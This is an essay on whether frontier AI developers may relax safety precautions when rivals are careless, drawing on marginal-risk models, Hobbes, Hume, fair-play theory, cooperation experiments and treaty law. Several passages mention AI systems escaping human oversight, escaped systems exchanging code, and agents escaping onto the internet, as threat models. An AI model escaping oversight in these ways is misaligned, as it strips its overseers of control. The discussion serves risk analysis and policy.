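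In the second model, the danger is a capability that anyone can already get from a rival for free. Suppose that 100 people a year want help making a biological weapon, and that an unguarded AI gives each person who uses it a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Either of two unguarded AIs would reach 95 of these people on its own, and together they would reach all 100. The first release causes an average of 0.095 attacks a year. The second adds 0.005, a nineteenth as much, because it reaches only five people who missed the first. If the first had already reached everyone, the second would add nothing.

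In the third model, harm equals the square of the developers' total recklessness. Each of the five developers adds 1 to the total if careful and 5 if careless. When all are careful, the total is 5 and the harm is 25. If one becomes careless, the total rises to 9 and the harm to 81, an increase of 56. If the other four are already careless, the fifth developer's carelessness raises the total from 21 to 25 and the harm from 441 to 625, an increase of 184.

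| How risks combine | What carelessness adds when the other four are careful | What it adds when they are careless | Effect on the duty, judging by consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 3.8 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points | Barely weaker |
| Capability already free from a rival | 0.095 attacks a year | At most 0.005 attacks a year | Almost gone |
| Harm rises with the square | 56 units | 184 units | Much stricter |

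In the third model, the rivals' defection more than triples the value of the fifth developer's precautions. If the developer previously owed a precaution costing up to some amount for each unit of harm avoided, it may now owe one costing more than three times as much. Its duty would grow because its own carelessness has become more dangerous, not because it has been given a share of the rivals' work.

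Harm can rise this way when careless systems interact, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of systems (5 systems make 10 pairs, and 10 make 45). It can also rise this way when emergencies overwhelm the people who respond to them. A town with one fire engine may save one burning house but lose a second that catches fire at the same time. The exact square is arbitrary, and the result holds as long as each further unit of recklessness does more damage than the last. That can't continue forever, because the number of people a catastrophe can kill is limited. Near that limit, each further unit adds less harm than the one before.

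### Which AI harms fit which model

Harms to individual users count in full even if a rival would cause similar harms. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and models that assist suicide attempts, and argue that such harms are likely to grow with the number of people exposed. If two companies' chatbots give dangerous advice, they mostly hurt different people.

Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues note that two AI systems with a 1% chance each could double the probability of such an event, which is very close to the 1.99% calculated with the first model. They also suggest that several escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would make the third model relevant.

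But developers build their systems with similar technology, so their failures may not be independent. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay from the AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, concedes this in a footnote. In the extreme case, a single unknown fact about the technology determines whether everyone's safeguards work, and the total risk equals that of the most careless developer. The first developer to become careless then raises the risk from 1% to 5%, and the next adds nothing. Loss of control would then be closer to the second model. Nobody knows how independent the failures would be, so a developer shouldn't assume the answer that suits it.

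The second model applies most naturally to misuse of dangerous knowledge, although Williams and colleagues doubt that the necessary conditions hold in practice. An attacker may not know about the rival's unguarded model, or may find it awkward to use, particularly if they have to run it on their own computers. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together. In the example above, 90 of the 100 people would find both models. If using both raised their chance of success by a tenth, the second release would cause a further 0.009 attacks a year, almost twice as many as it causes by reaching the five newcomers.

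A developer can also be wrong about its rival. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model should be harder, especially when companies keep some of their safeguards confidential. If there is a 20% chance that the rival's safeguards work, the expected harm from the developer dropping its own is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.095, or 0.023 attacks a year, nearly five times the original estimate.

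### Marginal risk as a standard

All three models use marginal risk as the standard. A developer that applied this standard consistently would sometimes have to do more because of its rivals, and in the first model it would have almost no excuse for doing less. Marginal risk is therefore less permissive than it is reputed to be. The case for doing less depends on assuming the second model, and a developer has to show that this model fits.

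The best argument for the standard is that useless precautions use up effort that could save people elsewhere. Parfit supports this side as well, with an example in which I am one of four people whose weight on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten people elsewhere by myself. If I credit myself with saving a quarter of the miners, I will stay, and the ten will die. Parfit thinks I should consider what difference my leaving would make, and so go to save the ten. Similarly, a company might do better to protect its model weights from thieves than to perfect a filter for information that anyone can download.

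The argument is particularly relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but acknowledges that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these alternatives. Such comparisons are possible in principle. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk, by contrast, is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

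Fixed limits have their own problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body, warns that a standard frozen at, say, 2023 levels would not reflect real changes in the threats and could handicap careful developers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old rules put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a pause. He does not think Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure. He wants companies to get as much safety as they can relative to the commercial harm they accept.

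That pressure remains when a company switches to marginal risk. GovAI argues that an exception for careless rivals gives a company an incentive to claim that its model adds little risk, even when that isn't true. After the switch, staff have a reason to exaggerate what a competitor's model can do, rather than to understate what their own can do.

*Marginal risk is BS* criticizes the standard more directly. It describes a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns of a second one that is just as bad. The essay argues that this obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. That conclusion is consistent with the first model, in which the second laboratory reduces the first's contribution to the monthly risk only from 1 percentage point to 0.99.

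The essay also argues that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be between a third and a tenth of the total, and that a reduction of this size would hardly make a risk of human extinction acceptable. In the first model, when all five developers are careless, removing one would lower the risk from 22.6% to 18.5%, so its marginal risk is a little under a fifth of the total.

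A commenter replied with a case in which the fraction is much smaller. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and any such AI has a 10% chance of being safe enough not to. The first one built determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The author accepted that the simple calculation needed correcting.

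But the comparison with a world without the third developer can be misleading. In the example, that developer has about a 33% chance of finishing first, so raising its own chance of success at safety from 10% to 50% would cut the overall risk by about 13 points. A company could therefore truthfully report that its presence adds less than 3 points of risk while neglecting precautions that would remove more than four times that much. A developer deciding how careful to be should instead compare the risk if it is careful with the risk if it is careless.

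### When every developer uses the standard

Things get worse when all five developers measure themselves against one another. In the first model, suppose they all start at 1% and each may relax whenever doing so adds less than one percentage point to the total risk. The first developer moves from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.96 points, and the others follow. After four rounds they are all at 5%. All twenty steps followed the rule, but the total risk has risen from 4.9% to 22.6%. They could keep going without breaking the rule, because in this model raising one developer's risk by one point always adds less than one point to the total.

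Small increases in risk can add up, like the beans in Glover's example, which are taken one at a time from everybody's plate. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, explains that it can happen when developers compare a new model with the riskiest models already available instead of with a world without modern AI. Each model then looks only slightly riskier than the last. *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can get round a limit on each step by taking smaller steps more often, keeping the same overall pace.

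In the second model, this can happen suddenly. Once one developer gives away a dangerous capability, the other four can each say that their own release adds almost nothing. If all four release theirs and a regulator later persuades the first developer to withdraw its model, attackers can still use the other four. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid those risks, but the companies that pose them can, and those companies can also call Anthropic's risks unavoidable.

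Comparing a developer with its rivals needn't lower safety standards. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the minimum standard stays the same or rises as safety improves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with AI developers' inconsistent and shifting baselines, which could let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone noticing. A developer that compares itself with a defector lets the defector determine its minimum standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people.

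A limit on total risk would stop the creep, if someone could measure that risk and divide the allowance among developers. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to bring aggregate risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable. Until such a limit exists, a developer can ask, before relaxing a safeguard, what would happen if every rival reasoned the same way. It should also check whether its rivals' carelessness calls for a stronger safeguard. If several companies' AI agents were already escaping onto the internet and straining the people who defend it, one more escape could do more damage than the first, and tighter containment would matter more.

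## Does a duty of restraint lapse when rivals free-ride?

A safeguard may go on preventing harm after every rival has dropped its own, but the one developer still maintaining it may raise either of two objections, both much older than AI. It could say that holding back alone will ruin it, or that it owes nothing to companies that free-ride, taking the benefits of others' restraint without showing any themselves.

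### Hobbes and Hume on complying alone

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without a government strong enough to make them keep their agreements. He thought reason would still recommend certain rules to them, which he called laws of nature, such as seeking peace and treating one another as equals. In chapter 15 he argued that these laws always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect. But they do not always bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, because someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin.

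This gives a developer less freedom than it may seem to. The inner duty requires what Hobbes calls "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", which for a developer would presumably mean working for an agreement that all its rivals could rely on. Hobbes adds that anyone who refuses to comply, despite having enough security that others will, is seeking war. His exception is for people facing ruin. Losing some customers during a three-month delay is not ruin, and even bankruptcy leaves a company's staff and shareholders alive.

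Hobbes also held that, without a government, any reasonable suspicion that the other side won't keep its part of an agreement makes the agreement void, and each side judges for itself whether its suspicion is reasonable. Yet he denied that anyone is fit to judge their own case. OpenAI and Anthropic each judge their own case when they decide whether their rivals' carelessness is enough to loosen their own commitments.

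The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law. The man's regard for justice no longer helps keep him or anyone else safe, so he may arm himself with any sword he can seize, whoever owns it, and look after himself "without concern for those who no longer merit his care and attention". Hume says that a nation whose enemies observe no rules of war must likewise drop the rules where they no longer serve any purpose, and make the fighting as bloody as possible for the first aggressors.

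Hume thinks justice binds people because it benefits society, so it stops binding them where it does no good. A developer that accepts this reasoning has to ask whether its precautions still do any good. Its precautions do almost as much good as before if its accidents would be independent of its rivals'. Hume also holds that even where justice does not bind people, "the laws of humanity" would still require them to treat gently any creatures too weak to enforce a claim of justice.

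### Self-preservation and reciprocity

Hobbes bases his exception on self-preservation, since complying can endanger the person who complies. Hume's remark about people who "no longer merit" care suggests reciprocity as well, the idea that the ruffians have forfeited something by their conduct. Companies tend to conflate the two, because a rival that defects can endanger a developer and treat it unfairly at the same time.

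A developer may be able to plead self-preservation or unfairness but not both, though. Suppose a developer is close to bankruptcy because its rivals, who are all as careful as anyone could ask, make better products. It could save itself by skipping its safety tests, but it could plead only self-preservation, since no rival has done anything wrong. Now suppose a developer has huge profits and a two-year lead, and its rivals all skip their tests. It has a fair complaint against them, but it can easily afford its own tests and is in no danger.

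Self-preservation and reciprocity also differ in whom they can be used against. Hume's virtuous man may take a sword from an owner who has done him no harm, and Hume thinks it no crime for survivors of a shipwreck to seize whatever will save them. So self-preservation can sometimes outweigh the claims of innocent people, but reciprocity can't, because it is a complaint against those who defected. A developer that releases an untested model because its rivals did so puts people outside the industry at risk. It would therefore have to justify the release as self-preservation, and losing market share is not much like the mortal danger in Hume's examples.

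### The principle of fair play

The best-known modern account of reciprocity in common schemes is the principle of fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise version in 1955, as Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, explains. When people carry on a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, Hart argued, those who have followed the rules have a right to similar conduct from those who benefited. John Rawls set out fuller conditions in 1964:

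- The scheme is just, and everyone in it benefits.
- It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least some loss of freedom.
- A person could enjoy the benefits without contributing, provided that most others contribute.
- The person has accepted the benefits.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, each participant owes this duty to the others who cooperate, because their cooperation makes the benefits possible.

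Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that the principle would let people impose obligations on others by giving them benefits they hadn't requested. In his example, some residents of a neighbourhood of 365 adults find a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to entertain the rest. After 138 days it is your turn. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it, but you would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks you surely don't have to take your turn.

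Simmons replies that you received the benefit without accepting it. He thinks that to accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In his example, a man called Jones votes against digging a neighbourhood well and refuses to help pay for it, then goes there every night to take water. Simmons thinks Jones owes his share because he went out of his way to get the benefit, even though he never agreed to anything.

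Police patrols are a harder case, because people can avoid their protection only by moving away. Simmons calls such benefits "open". He thinks people accept an open benefit only if they understand that it comes from others' cooperation and consider it worth what they must contribute. Most recipients probably don't meet both conditions. George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, doesn't require acceptance. He thinks recipients have a duty to do their share if the goods are worth what they must contribute, anyone can be presumed to want the goods, and the scheme divides benefits and burdens fairly.

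This dispute matters for AI because safety from catastrophe is an open benefit. A developer can't decline to live in the safer world that its rivals' restraint creates. On Simmons's view, it might owe those rivals nothing if it sincerely thought the restraint wasn't worth the sacrifice. On Klosko's view, it could still owe them its share, since few goods are more indispensable than survival. Simmons answers that Klosko is relying on a natural duty to help supply essential goods, not on fairness. If Simmons is right, the duty would not depend on a cooperative scheme.

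### How many defectors a scheme can survive

Rawls's requirement that nearly everyone cooperate could make duties of fair play lapse easily, but Simmons sees no need for it. He imagines a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure, although the pressure would hold up even if half the residents watered. He thinks a resident who breaks this inefficient ban still takes unfair advantage of those who keep it. In his view, others' neglect does not justify one's own, even if a third or half of the members neglect their part.

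May argues similarly that cooperative rules in general would be unworkably fragile if they lost their force at the first violation. Other things being equal, a violation does suspend the duty not to sanction the violator. In May's example, Anne takes a phone call in the quiet car of a train and refuses to stop. Bruno, in the next seat, may fetch the conductor, but he may not throw her phone out of the window. Presumably he may not start making calls either, since that would disturb everyone else in the car.

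A duty of fair play can still lapse. In the case of the five developers, suppose that the shared research programme can run on 300 million dollars instead of 500 million, and that three developers have paid 100 million each. A fourth that uses the programme's results without paying takes advantage of those three, and the fifth's failure to pay does not excuse it. But if nobody else has paid, there are no results to use and no contributors to exploit. Fair play therefore gives the last developer no reason to pay in the original case, where all four rivals defected, because none of them made a sacrifice that it could take advantage of.

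### Experiments on conditional cooperation

Schemes can also fail gradually, as people see others contributing less and do the same. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured this tendency in 44 students at the University of Zurich. In groups of four, each student had 20 tokens, worth real money, to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing one cost the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earned the other three 1.2 in total. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If three gave everything and one gave nothing, the free-rider got 44 and the others got 24 each.

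Each student chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll selected one member of each group whose table would count, and the ordinary contributions of the other three determined which entry applied. Any entry could therefore cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

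| Pattern in the student's table | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more when others gave more | 22 | 50% |
| Gave nothing, whatever others gave | 13 | 30% |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | 6 | 14% |
| Something else | 3 | 7% |

The students in the first row are called conditional cooperators. Only four of them matched the others' average exactly, and most of the rest tended to give less. Fewer than 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a "self-serving bias".

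Later research broadly supports the pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common type of behaviour and free-riding was frequent. The share of conditional cooperators depends on who takes part. In one three-country comparison, it was about 81% among American participants, 44% among Austrians and 42% among Japanese. FORRT's database entry *Are people conditionally cooperative?* classes a 2009 Russian replication as mixed, because the share of conditional cooperators was similar to the Swiss share but the split among the other types differed. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found more conditional cooperation when people had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would do more harm to someone who had cooperated first.

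Matching can destroy a scheme that most of its members would like to keep. Suppose three of four members each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3. Fischbacher and colleagues think this kind of decline may explain why contributions fall in almost all repeated versions of the game. The self-serving bias would make contributions fall faster.

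None of this settles what people ought to do. In the Zurich game, giving a token costs the giver 0.6 and earns the others 1.2, however little the others give. So the students who gave less when others gave less weren't avoiding a higher cost, and their tokens would have done just as much good as before. Many of them were probably responding to what seemed fair. The experiment is good evidence that many people feel they should reciprocate, but that feeling could be mistaken. The students also tended to give a little less than the others did, which is a reason for suspicion when a company decides for itself what reciprocity allows.

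The game also has no bystanders. Withholding tokens hurts only the other players, some of whom may have withheld theirs, whereas a developer that drops a precaution can endanger people who aren't developing AI.

### Do AI developers share a scheme?

Fair play applies to AI developers only if some of them make sacrifices under a common arrangement from which others benefit. One candidate is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds.

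But each company sets its own thresholds, and no clause in the text releases a company if the others break their word. The commitments look more like sixteen separate promises than one shared scheme. If sixteen friends each announce that they are giving up smoking, one friend's lapse doesn't release the others, whereas the members of a car pool can fairly stop collecting someone who never takes a turn at driving.

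A company could bring the Seoul promises closer to a scheme by using them to its advantage. If it told legislators that no new law was necessary because the industry had already committed itself, it would be seeking a benefit that other companies' restraint had made possible, much as Jones does when he takes water from the well. It would then owe those companies its own restraint in return.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a better example of a scheme. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This involves some sacrifice, since a company that discloses a flaw may help its competitors or embarrass itself. Companies have to join to get the benefit, so members accept it in Simmons's sense. A member that reads the others' warnings and hides its own is free-riding. But because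 the burden members share is reporting, fair play within the Forum requires them to report but doesn't require them to pause.

In 2026 several groups called for a scheme to cover the pace of development. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed in July. On 3 September *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five lawmakers, from New York, Illinois and California, want the companies to negotiate it jointly and third parties to be able to verify it. Their demand implies that no such framework existed then, and at the end of November Altman and Brockman were still only proposing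 shared limits. So developers apparently have no scheme for pacing, although they do have one for sharing warnings.

Without a scheme for pacing, fair play does not require a developer to slow down, but it does not permit conduct that is wrong for other reasons. Someone who has never signed a lease on a flat owes no rent for it, but still may not damage it. Bores and colleagues appeal to a duty that does not depend on fair play when they write that the companies have a "moral responsibility" to address the challenges "they have set in motion". A company that creates a danger has that responsibility even if it has no competitors. But the lawmakers mainly want companies to meet it by coordinating. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they do not ask any company to stop alone.

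### The public has not defected

Most of the people protected by a developer's restraint are not developers. The view that restraint lapses when rivals free-ride overlooks them, because it treats restraint as something developers owe each other. Suppose two factories have each promised a village downstream not to dump waste in the river, and one breaks its promise. The other may have a complaint against the first, but that doesn't justify poisoning the villagers, who have broken no promise and can still demand that the second factory keep its word.

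A developer can't put much of the blame on the public, even though customers reward the fastest company and voters elect governments that decline to regulate. Many of the people at risk have never used the products, many have no vote in the countries where the developers are based, and even paying customers haven't agreed to a higher chance of a pandemic.

A better reply is that the public may not want a developer to keep a precaution that no longer protects anyone, such as a filter for information that a rival already gives away. That can relax a duty, but the developer would have to show that the precaution is useless, and a rival's bad behaviour alone wouldn't show this.

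A developer can also owe the same restraint to two groups. It owes its payment into the research fund partly to the other companies that pay and partly to everyone the research might protect. If the other companies stop paying, they lose their claim, but the developer still owes the public. Philosophers disagree about whether it then owes more than its fair share.

### How treaty law handles a breach

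Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the main rule in international law on when one party's breach of a treaty releases the others. It covers only a "material breach", in which a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties and one commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend it.

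The rules are narrower for treaties with more parties. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, but must keep observing it towards everyone else. Without the parties' unanimous agreement, a state may suspend its obligations towards all of them only if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually illustrate this rule with disarmament treaties, because one state's secret weapons can endanger all the others.

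Under an exception in Article 60, a state may not respond to a breach by suspending provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, particularly bans on reprisals against them. If one army tortures its prisoners, Article 60 gives the other army no right to torture the prisoners it holds, who are not the ones who broke the treaty. Hume would have let a nation drop the rules of war against an enemy that observed none, but the Convention does not allow this for rules that protect people.

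The Convention also requires a state to notify the other parties before suspending a treaty and, except in cases of special urgency, to give them at least three months to object. OpenAI's promise to publicly acknowledge any loosening of its safeguards resembles this notice requirement. Under Article 60, Anthropic's prediction about its rivals wouldn't have released it from its promise to pause, though Anthropic was revising its own policy rather than suspending an agreement.

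Companies can't be parties to the Convention, so it applies to developers only by analogy. The analogy is useful because a future pacing agreement could contain both kinds of provision. A limit on how fast companies train new models would resemble disarmament. If one company secretly broke it, all the others would be worse off, and they would have a good case for suspending the limit. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be more like the protection of prisoners. The test protects outsiders, and skipping it would save a company time and money but wouldn't protect it from its rivals. A long pause is harder to classify, because it both protects outsiders and lets rivals get ahead. If a careless rival's lead would put outsiders in danger, their interests could favor either keeping the pause or ending it.

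## Must a developer do more than its fair share when others do less?

In the opening example, four of the five developers will pay nothing towards a 500-million-dollar research programme. Suppose the fifth accepts that it owes its own 100-million-dollar share to the people the research would protect. Philosophers have argued since at least 1981 over whether someone in this position also owes part of what the others failed to contribute, mostly using examples about famine, refugees and drowning children. Both sides agree that those who failed to contribute have acted wrongly.

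### Murphy's cap on sacrifice

The debate grew out of a worry about charity. Act-consequentialists think people must do whatever has the best results, so an affluent person must keep giving until another gift would hurt the giver as much as it helped anyone else. Liam Murphy calls this the optimizing principle of beneficence. *Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni 2012) repeats Murphy's example of an American student choosing between law school and graduate work in philosophy. On this principle, she should choose law and join the highest-paying firm that will hire her, so that she can give more away.

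Murphy's objection to the optimizing principle is that it demands so much only because most people ignore it. If every affluent person gave, none would have to give very much. Many critics object instead that morality can't demand so much. Murphy thinks this is the wrong complaint, because any moral theory can take over a person's life if circumstances are bad enough. An American parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may also have to take whatever job pays most.

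In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), Murphy proposed the compliance condition as a remedy, and he defended it at length in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). Under this condition, morality must not demand more of a person when others fail to comply than it would if everyone complied from now on. Murphy builds it into a "collective principle of beneficence", which DiGiovanni divides into three steps. A person first imagines a world in which everyone follows the optimizing principle. She then estimates how well off she would be there. Finally, she asks which of her real options would do others the most good without leaving her worse off than that.

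So Murphy limits how much she must sacrifice, but she must still do as much good as she can within that limit. Other people's failure to do their share can therefore change what she has to do without increasing how much she must sacrifice.

Suppose a river is about to flood a village of 100 houses, and each cartload of clay added to the bank protects one more house. Ten farmers could protect the whole village by bringing ten loads each, but five of them do nothing. The optimizing principle requires the other five to bring 20 loads each, provided the extra work is a smaller burden on them than the flood would be on the villagers. Murphy's principle requires only ten loads each, which leaves 50 houses to flood.

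Suppose an unfinished bank protects nobody, because the water pours through the gap. The optimizing principle still requires 20 loads each. Under Murphy's cap, the five farmers can bring only 50 loads between them, which would achieve nothing, so they should not bring any. They must instead put the same effort into whatever would help most, such as carrying people to higher ground or pressing the other five farmers to help.

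| What each of the five willing farmers must do | If every load helps | If only a finished bank helps |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing principle | Bring 20 loads | Bring 20 loads |
| Murphy's collective principle | Bring 10 loads | Put 10 loads' worth of effort into something else |
| A rule of doing one's original part regardless | Bring 10 loads | Bring 10 loads, which are wasted |

Murphy's principle can even require a farmer to bring more clay than her original share. If she can borrow a lorry and move 20 loads with the effort that ten would have taken by cart, she must move 20. Critics can miss this because "fair share" sounds like a fixed task. A commenter on the blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) imagines a patient, Bob, who needs two doses of a medicine, one from each of two people. One dose alone will only make him sick. The commenter says it would be absurd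 to give Bob a single dose if the other person doesn't contribute. The reply is that Murphy's view fixes the size of the sacrifice but not its form.

### Miller on who stays responsible

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller defends a similar limit with a different argument. When several people could carry out a rescue, he argues, the duty falls first on the group, which must divide it fairly. Justice then requires each person to do only their assigned part. If some don't do theirs, those who have done their own part have a reason to do what remains, and sometimes a humanitarian duty to do so.

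The two kinds of duty differ mainly in whether anyone has a right to the help and whether others may force someone to give it. Miller imagines a non-swimmer on a beach with a strong swimmer who is watching a bather drown. The bather has a right to rescue, and the non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. Now suppose there are two bathers and two swimmers, and one swimmer saves her bather while the other goes home. Miller's view seems to imply that nobody may use the same threat to make the first swimmer go back for the second bather, even if she ought to.

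According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Miller reasons that defectors, unlike a fallen tree, are moral agents who remain responsible for what they leave undone. Miller concludes that it would be wrong to impose the extra burden on someone who has complied.

The premise is true, but it does little to support Miller's conclusion. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, points out that innocent people can have a duty to help children orphaned by murder, just as they can if the parents died of natural causes. The children still need care, even though the murderer is fully responsible. Miller can accept this and call the duty humanitarian. The remaining disagreement is about whether the children have a right to the help and whether anyone may enforce the duty. That matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to make a careful developer do more than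 its fair share, but less to a developer that only wants to know what it ought to do.

### Two children and two rescuers

Murphy's view is harder to defend in a simple rescue case. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton 2011) describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children. Each could save one child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. If Jane never has to do more than her fair share, she is allowed to save one child and leave the other to drown.

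Murphy has a partial answer. DiGiovanni notes that if wading in has already ruined Jane's shoes, she may lose nothing more by saving the second child, and Murphy's principle then requires her to do it. DiGiovanni therefore adds an expensive watch on Jane's left wrist. She is holding the first child with her right hand and can reach the second only with her left, which would ruin the watch. If both passers-by had helped, the watch would have stayed dry, so losing it would take her over the cap. Few people would think the watch determines whether she must save the second child.

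The result looks worse when more people are drowning. Noggle's *Give Till It Hurts?* (2009) retells a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson in which 100 people are drowning and 100 bystanders are standing next to 100 life preservers. Only one bystander, Mel, is willing to help. Under the idea of fairness behind Murphy's cap, Mel may throw one life preserver and stop, leaving 99 people to drown.

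Readers of Murphy differ over how much of this he accepts. Horton takes him to accept that Jane need not save the second child. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report that Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. If they are right, he can avoid the conclusion that a rescuer may leave the second child in some of the drowning cases, but the exception wouldn't cover safety research, which is needed again with every new generation of models.

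### Is it unfair to ask for more?

Murphy thinks the optimizing principle raises no standard question of fairness, because it makes the same requirement of everyone, including the people who ignore it. He argues only that the objection to the principle is closely connected with fairness.

Horton thinks this concedes too much. He imagines a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do a month's extra work for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden demands a second month and says Jake can't call this unfair because every other prisoner is getting the same treatment. The warden has still treated Jake unfairly, because he broke their agreement, even if he did the same to everyone else. Horton argues that a principle requiring people to do more than their share is similarly unfair, because it divides a common task among the people who do contribute, when fairness requires dividing it equitably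 among everyone who *should*.

This supports the complaint of anyone who has to do more than their share, but it also weakens the case for an absolute cap, because unfairness comes in degrees and other considerations can outweigh it. If Jane would lose only a watch by making a second rescue, the unfairness to her is small, and a child's life easily outweighs it. If she had to sacrifice far more than her fair share, the unfairness might be decisive even though the benefit to others was still large. On Horton's view, the fifth developer's complaint would get stronger with every extra million it had to pay, but would never be strong enough to excuse it from a cheap precaution that might save many lives.

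*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) is more sceptical. It argues that critics of demanding moral theories gain nothing by objecting to the unfairness of the sacrifice instead of its size, because the people in danger can also complain of unfairness, and their complaint is usually stronger. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* points out that if compliers shouldn't have to suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should those who need help, who stand to lose much more. If John walks away, either Jane loses a watch or a child dies, and John is at fault either way, so it's hard to see how fairness could favour letting Jane keep her watch.

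### When does the sharing out happen?

A more technical objection is that working out anyone's fair share requires choosing a moment to measure the problem and count the people who could solve it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine adults arriving at the pond one after another, the first at 10.05 and the next twenty seconds later. Each arrival shrinks everyone's share, and there is no obvious moment to stop counting. One could also recalculate the shares whenever somebody leaves. If five of ten adults go home, the remaining five would each have to rescue two children instead of one. Murphy rejects this approach, which would amount to taking up the slack.

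Stemplowska adds a case, which she credits to Victor Tadros, of a super-rescuer who pulls all ten children out alone, with no detectable burden to himself. If each adult's duty is fixed from the start, the other nine apparently still have to save a child each, although no children are left in the water. If their duties have disappeared, what people owe does depend on what others have done.

That is a good objection to the view that each adult has a fixed task, but it is weaker against Murphy's principle as DiGiovanni describes it. Murphy says that demands must not *rise* as compliance falls, so they can still fall when somebody else has done the work. His principle requires the other nine adults to do as much good as they can within the cap, which may mean going home once the children are safe.

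A related problem arises when the danger comes from wrongdoing. Another commenter on the 2008 blog post asks how much German citizens had to risk to help prevent the Holocaust. If everyone had complied, Hitler would have given up his plan and nobody else would have had to do anything, so their fair share of preventing it seems to be nothing. A developer's fair share of cleaning up after a rival's reckless release would likewise seem to be nothing, since a rival that complied would have left nothing to clean up. Murphy's best answer may be that his cap is the total a person would owe to everybody under full compliance, including help for the poor and the sick. On that view, the person would still owe something and would have to give it where it does the most good.

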